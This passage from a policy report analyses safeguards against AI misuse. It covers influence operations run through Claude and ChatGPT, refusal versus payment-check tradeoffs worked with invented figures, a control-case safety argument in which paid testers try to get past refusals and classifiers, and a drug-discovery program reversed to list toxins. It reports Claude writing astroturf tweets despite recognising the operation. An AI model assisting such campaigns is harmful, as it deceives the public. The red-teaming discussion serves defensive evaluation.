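Claude sometimes failed to refuse even when it had the context to recognize an influence operation. The Kenyan operator told Claude to make batches of 50 tweets look like spontaneous comments from the public. The Emirates-linked operator gave it a standing instruction describing a "coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. Developers could train models to decline requests for fake grassroots support without much inconvenience to honest campaigners, who can publish under their own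 names.

Even so, an operator can easily replace a model that refuses. DC Weekly's notice suggests that GPT-3 was good enough in 2023, and people can now download much more capable models. About two weeks after ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the same user asked it to polish a report showing that the campaign had gone ahead. The user's reports also mentioned tests of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Refusals therefore keep some of the best tools from a campaign but probably do little to reduce the total amount of propaganda.

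### What removing accounts achieves

Removing a social media account can disrupt an operation more than banning its chatbot account, because a new social media account starts without followers. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and could get the same text from any of them. But one of No Bell's Facebook pages had gathered about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, while three newer pages had almost none.

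Operators try to avoid starting over. A No Bell page called Kenya Watchtower was originally named Farmtown5, so its administrators had apparently acquired it from someone else. The Malaysian system made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them for propaganda. Data Center Bandwagon's operators planned backup accounts and kept their activities separate so that Facebook would not connect them. These precautions take time and money, so platform enforcement makes operations slower and more expensive even when it does not end them.

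The effect of enforcement on reach is harder to judge. In the campaign against Takaichi, platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days, according to the ChatGPT user. The surviving YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each, and the campaign's most-viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108. The removals may have stopped the campaign from growing, but its remaining posts drew so few views that it might have failed anyway.

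Platforms also cannot remove content from every outlet. Meta could delete No Bell's pages but not the articles on African news websites, and no social network can take a radio station off the air. After journalists exposed DC Weekly, its operators quickly set up similar sites. Editors who check whether an author exists could stop some planted articles, whether a person or an AI wrote them. X could have limited the harm from Grok's sexualised images by not publishing them automatically, but the owners of outlets used in influence operations are sometimes involved themselves and so may not block the content.

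Operators can turn platform enforcement against their critics. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described provoking a dissident called Hui Bo into angry replies on X, then filing thousands of complaints about those replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the complaints. But when it checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and searches for his name returned impostor accounts instead of his own.

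## Choosing where to put safeguards

It takes money and staff time to remove fake accounts, block payments and train models to refuse harmful requests, so somebody has to decide which of these safeguards to strengthen first. The best choice can depend on what users do after a model refuses them, which few people measure.

### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 people a year ask a chatbot for help with a fraud. The chatbot helps half of them, and one in ten of those it helps then takes money from a victim, so there are 1,000 × 50% × 10% = 50 frauds a year.

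Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with fraud, it helps half of them, and that help leads to a fraud 10% of the time. There is only enough money for one improvement. The developer could train the chatbot to refuse more often, so that it helps only 10% of the people who ask, or banks could check payments more carefully, which would halve the chance that help leads to a fraud. If the chatbot is the only source of help, stronger refusals would leave 10 frauds and payment checks would leave 25, so the money should go to refusals.

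The answer changes if 60% of the people whom the chatbot refuses try another model, and that model helps 80% of them.

| Frauds per year | No other model | Refused users can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 50 | 74 |
| Stronger refusals | 10 | 53 |
| Better payment checks | 25 | 37 |
| Both | 5 | 27 |

With neither improvement, the chatbot helps 500 people and refuses 500. Of those refused, 300 try the other model and 240 get help from it, so 740 people get help and 74 of them commit a fraud. With stronger refusals, the chatbot helps 100 people and refuses 900. Of those refused, 540 try the other model and 432 get help, so 532 people get help and about 53 commit a fraud. With payment checks instead, 740 people still get help, but the checks apply to all of them, whichever model helped, and reduce the number of frauds from 74 to 37.

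The other model helps 48% of the people the chatbot refuses (60% × 80%), so stronger refusals prevent about 21 frauds instead of 40. Payment checks prevent more frauds than before because there are more to stop. The two improvements prevent the same number of frauds when about 23% of refused users find help elsewhere.

The quality of the other model matters too. If its help were half as likely to lead to a fraud, stronger refusals and payment checks would leave almost the same number of frauds, 31.6 and 31. If its developer also cut its help to 10%, only about 15 frauds would remain, far fewer than with the payment checks. Developers can therefore prevent much more fraud together than one of them can alone, as long as no good model without refusals is easy to get.

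### What someone would have to measure

Developers can measure how often their model helps with misuse if testers use the pretexts that real users would. Researchers can measure this for other models by giving each one the same requests, as Heiding and Lermen did with six chatbots.

The share of refused users who switch is much harder to find. A host may see only that an account has become inactive, which could mean that the person gave up, opened another account or went to a competitor. The cases described earlier suggest that the share varies widely. Switching took no effort on the platform for life scientists, which could forward refused requests automatically. By contrast, few of Grok's free users on X seem to have paid to continue, though some may have moved to the free app. Police could ask people they arrest which tools they tried and in what order, but those people may differ from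 people who are never caught.

An average success rate can also mislead when the people most likely to succeed are also the most willing to switch. In the example, suppose that 15% of the people willing to switch turn help into a fraud, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. The average is still 10%, but stronger refusals prevent only about 11 frauds instead of 21, because they mostly stop people who were unlikely to succeed.

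Banks have better data on the last step because they record losses. A bank could first introduce a new check for randomly chosen customers and compare their losses with everyone else's. The bank usually cannot tell whether a model helped with a particular fraud, but it doesn't need to, because the check works the same way in either case.

Such measures can do far more than halve the harm. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would get 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in anti-spam technology. If so, the technology stops more than 99% of spam, although ordinary spam is probably easier to recognise than a carefully targeted fraud.

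### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A developer also has to decide whether its own safeguards are good enough to release a model. It can justify this decision with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Once that stops being true, the developer needs a control case, in which it argues that its safeguards keep the risk low.

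Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote an example of a control case. The developer has to show that the expected harm from its assistant stays below a chosen threshold:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. Paid testers try to get answers past the refusals and classifiers. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The results show how much time it takes to get a given number of useful answers.
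3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts when they do something that would normally get them banned, but each ban adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.
4. An uplift model, the risk formula given earlier, turns these times into an estimate of yearly harm.
5. Testing continues after release. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

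The fourth step depends heavily on how patient attackers are. Suppose an attacker would succeed after 30 days with an unguarded model and after 90 days with a guarded one. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, the safeguards prevent 80% of the successes. If three tenths would persist for 90 days, they prevent only 40%. (These numbers are invented too.)

Attackers' patience, the number of attempts and the damage from each success are among the weakest inputs. All three come from experts' judgement, and there are few large attacks to check them against. The estimated risk is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage, so if either is ten times too low, the estimated risk is too. These two inputs cancel out when a developer compares two sets of safeguards against the same attackers. The method is therefore better at showing which safeguards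 are stronger than at showing that the risk is below a threshold, which is the purpose of the safety case.

The testers' results are firmer because somebody measured them. But testers cannot legally buy stolen identities, so experts have to estimate how much time buying them would save an attacker. Testers may also get bored, or go easy on a company whose success benefits them. Clymer and colleagues recommend giving testers bonuses for getting past the safeguards, but no shares in the company.

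The one-month deadline comes with a simulation in which someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every question. The simulated risk took three months to cross the threshold, which left the developer enough time. This result depends on the example's assumptions, especially that an attack takes at least two weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues accept that such a case is hard to make where a few requests can do serious harm. It would therefore suit biological weapons much better than phishing, where one request may be enough.

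Even for biological weapons, the example covers only novices with less than $30,000. It assumes that the assistant cannot raise the risk above the threshold by helping anyone else, but a trained scientist may gain more from a good model than a novice does. The method also fails for open-weight models, which the developer cannot restrict or repair after release.

### Comparing a model with what already exists

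For open-weight models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. It has six steps, which they applied to the automated search for flaws in software:

| Step | Their answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state could use a model to find flaws |
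| Risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools for this |
| Existing defences | Several layers of security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers using open models this way |
| Ease of defending against the added risk | Defenders can use models too, and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

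Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. The fourth answer is out of date now that attackers have built exploit_agent, which used local models among others. The last assumption now depends partly on vetted access to the strongest models. The conclusion may have been right in 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved, but a government that still relied on it would underestimate the danger.

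For fake sexual images, they found a considerable marginal risk, mainly because people could train open models to depict a particular person. They thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, some of which run on a phone, but feasible to act against models made to produce fake sexual images. Working through the steps can therefore help people decide where to intervene as well as how worried to be.

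Few researchers complete this analysis. Kapoor and colleagues found it incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they examined. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm a model will lead to, because further training can weaken its safeguards.

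A safeguard can look more effective when measured against marginal risk than against total harm, and which measure matters more depends on who is deciding. In the fraud example, withdrawing the chatbot completely would reduce the number of frauds from 74 to 48 if its users behaved like people it had refused. Its marginal risk is therefore 26 frauds, although it helped with 50. Stronger refusals would prevent about 21 frauds, which is 80% of the marginal risk but only 28% of the total. The first figure looks excellent to a developer deciding whether to release the chatbot, but the second matters more to a government deciding how to spend money.

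This reasoning also creates a problem when several developers use it, because each can point to the others' models and say that withdrawing its own would achieve little, even if withdrawing all of them would prevent most of the harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not bring about coordination. They also say it is not a complete method for deciding on a release, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits.

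### Harm prevented and legitimate use lost

In Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff, multiplying the value ratio by the targetedness ratio gives the harm a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

One example is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic. In 2021, two researchers reversed that setting to see what would happen. Within a few hours, a 2015 MacBook had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, including some the program predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

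If a company hosted such a program, it could block very toxic results. Most people looking for medicines would hardly notice. With invented numbers, take 100,000 legitimate searches worth $10 each and ten attempts at misuse with an expected harm of $50,000 each:

- The value ratio is (10 ÷ 100,000) × ($50,000 ÷ $10) = 0.5, so the program does more good than harm even with no restriction.
- Closing it down would stop all use and all misuse, for a targetedness ratio of 1 and a result of 0.5. That would be a mistake.
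- A filter that stops 90% of the misuse and 1% of the legitimate searches has a targetedness ratio of 90 and a result of 45. It prevents $450,000 of harm and costs $10,000 in lost use.

The company could block even less legitimate work by approving researchers who need toxic results to develop treatments. A filter for phishing emails would be far harder to justify because it would also block a large share of honest emails. For phishing, Anderljung and Hazell prefer logging suspicious requests and investigating users who make them repeatedly.

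The ratio can be misleading if people have alternatives. MegaSyn's creators used publicly available data and software, so a determined chemist could build something similar. The filter would then prevent less harm, but honest users could switch too, so less value would be lost. The ratio could stay at 45 even if the filter prevented almost no harm, so anyone using the ratio should also estimate the total harm prevented. Anderljung and Hazell think measures outside AI, such as screening by companies that make chemicals to order, probably matter even more here.

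### Who should act and who should pay

None of these methods determines who should be responsible for a safeguard. Economists often favour giving responsibility to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* uses this principle to criticise an American bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable precautions. The article argues that providers are unlikely to be the least-cost avoiders.

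*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* accepts the same principle but puts more responsibility on the manufacturer. It argues that because some people will always misuse a widely available product, the only way to prevent the resulting problems is to design the product to withstand misuse. The two articles disagree more about who can prevent harm cheaply than about fairness, and who can do so depends on the kind of misuse.

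| Who could act | What it can do fairly cheaply | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Filter training data and train refusals before release | Customers may prefer a less restrictive model |
| Host | Review whole accounts and close them | It loses paying customers |
| Platform or app store | Stop harmful output or tools from spreading | Popular content and apps make money |
| Payment firm | Cut off a seller | It may not know what the seller offers |
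| Victim's bank, employer or email provider | Block payments, install updates, filter messages | Customers and staff dislike delays and false alarms |

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) adds chip makers, cloud computing companies and data suppliers to the list. These companies are further from the misuse than the developer is, so they usually have even less information about it.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model but acknowledge that these "impose a great cost on the rest of society" while developers keep the profits. The burden goes beyond software and staff, since everyone has to learn that a realistic video may be fake. The two think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden but know of no legal way to make them do so.

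One answer is to have one party do the work and another pay for it. If preventing a fraud costs a bank $5 and a developer $40 (again, invented figures), the bank should do the work, but a charge on developers could cover the $5. The charge would be hard to divide fairly because banks rarely know which model a fraudster used. If it were based on revenue, careful and careless developers would pay the same rate, and someone who gives a model away would pay nothing.

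The law already makes some companies pay for other people's crimes. Anderljung and Hazell mention the American rule that lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50. Somebody else must then bear the rest of the loss, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. The rule works well because they can monitor transactions and the loss has a clear price, so it would be much harder to apply to a fake nude or a false rumour.

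Developers could face similar pressure through the courts. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as a financial incentive to find and prevent harm before releasing a model. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers liability after the event inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with safety testing. Developers may prefer not to look for misuse, because if they find a form they cannot prevent, they have to admit that they are knowingly releasing a dangerous model.

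Outside testing would reduce that problem. Ramakrishnan wants governments or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead the tests. They would also require every host of open or closed models to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This seems a sensible minimum, because hosts already have the data. The requirement would not cover people who run models at home, and Kapoor and colleagues note that it is still unclear how responsibility is divided between the developer and the user of an open model. They want developers to state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others.

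### Where safety staff should work

Safeguards also need people to run them. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a security specialist at a software company, argues that the field wrongly treats AI laboratories as the natural place for safety staff. It calls this the "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that safety work ends where the product is made. Airlines have their own safety staff even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. American banking guidance from 2011 makes each bank responsible for the risks of the financial models it uses, including those it buys from others.

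The essay proposes staffing in proportion to the number of people affected. A system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week would need one part-time owner with the authority to stop it. One that affects more than a million would need a responsible owner, a separate team to test the system and an internal auditor.

The essay also claims that there is a shortage of funded jobs rather than capable people, citing a leading training programme that accepts only 4–7% of applicants. This is weak evidence because a low acceptance rate does not show how many rejected applicants could do the work. Much of the essay also concerns systems that fail on their own. For misuse, the organisation that needs staff may not use AI at all, such as a small bank whose customers receive AI-written messages. The essay allows for this by including organisations that deal with AI adopters.

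There are good reasons to keep many specialists in AI labs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* lists access to the newest models, talented colleagues and computing power, though it disputes that these make a lab job worthwhile. For preventing misuse, the host's ability to see activity across all its users is probably more important. A team that improves one classifier at the host can protect against misuse by anyone who uses its models, whereas a bank's team protects only the bank and its customers.

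*Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, another version of the essay, gives the strongest reply. It concedes that laboratories' own controls must come first for biological weapons and other threats of mass death, because no organisation downstream could undo the damage. After ordinary fraud, however, a bank can refund the customer and improve its checks before the next attempt. Many banks and email providers already have security teams, which may need training about AI more than they need new colleagues from a laboratory.
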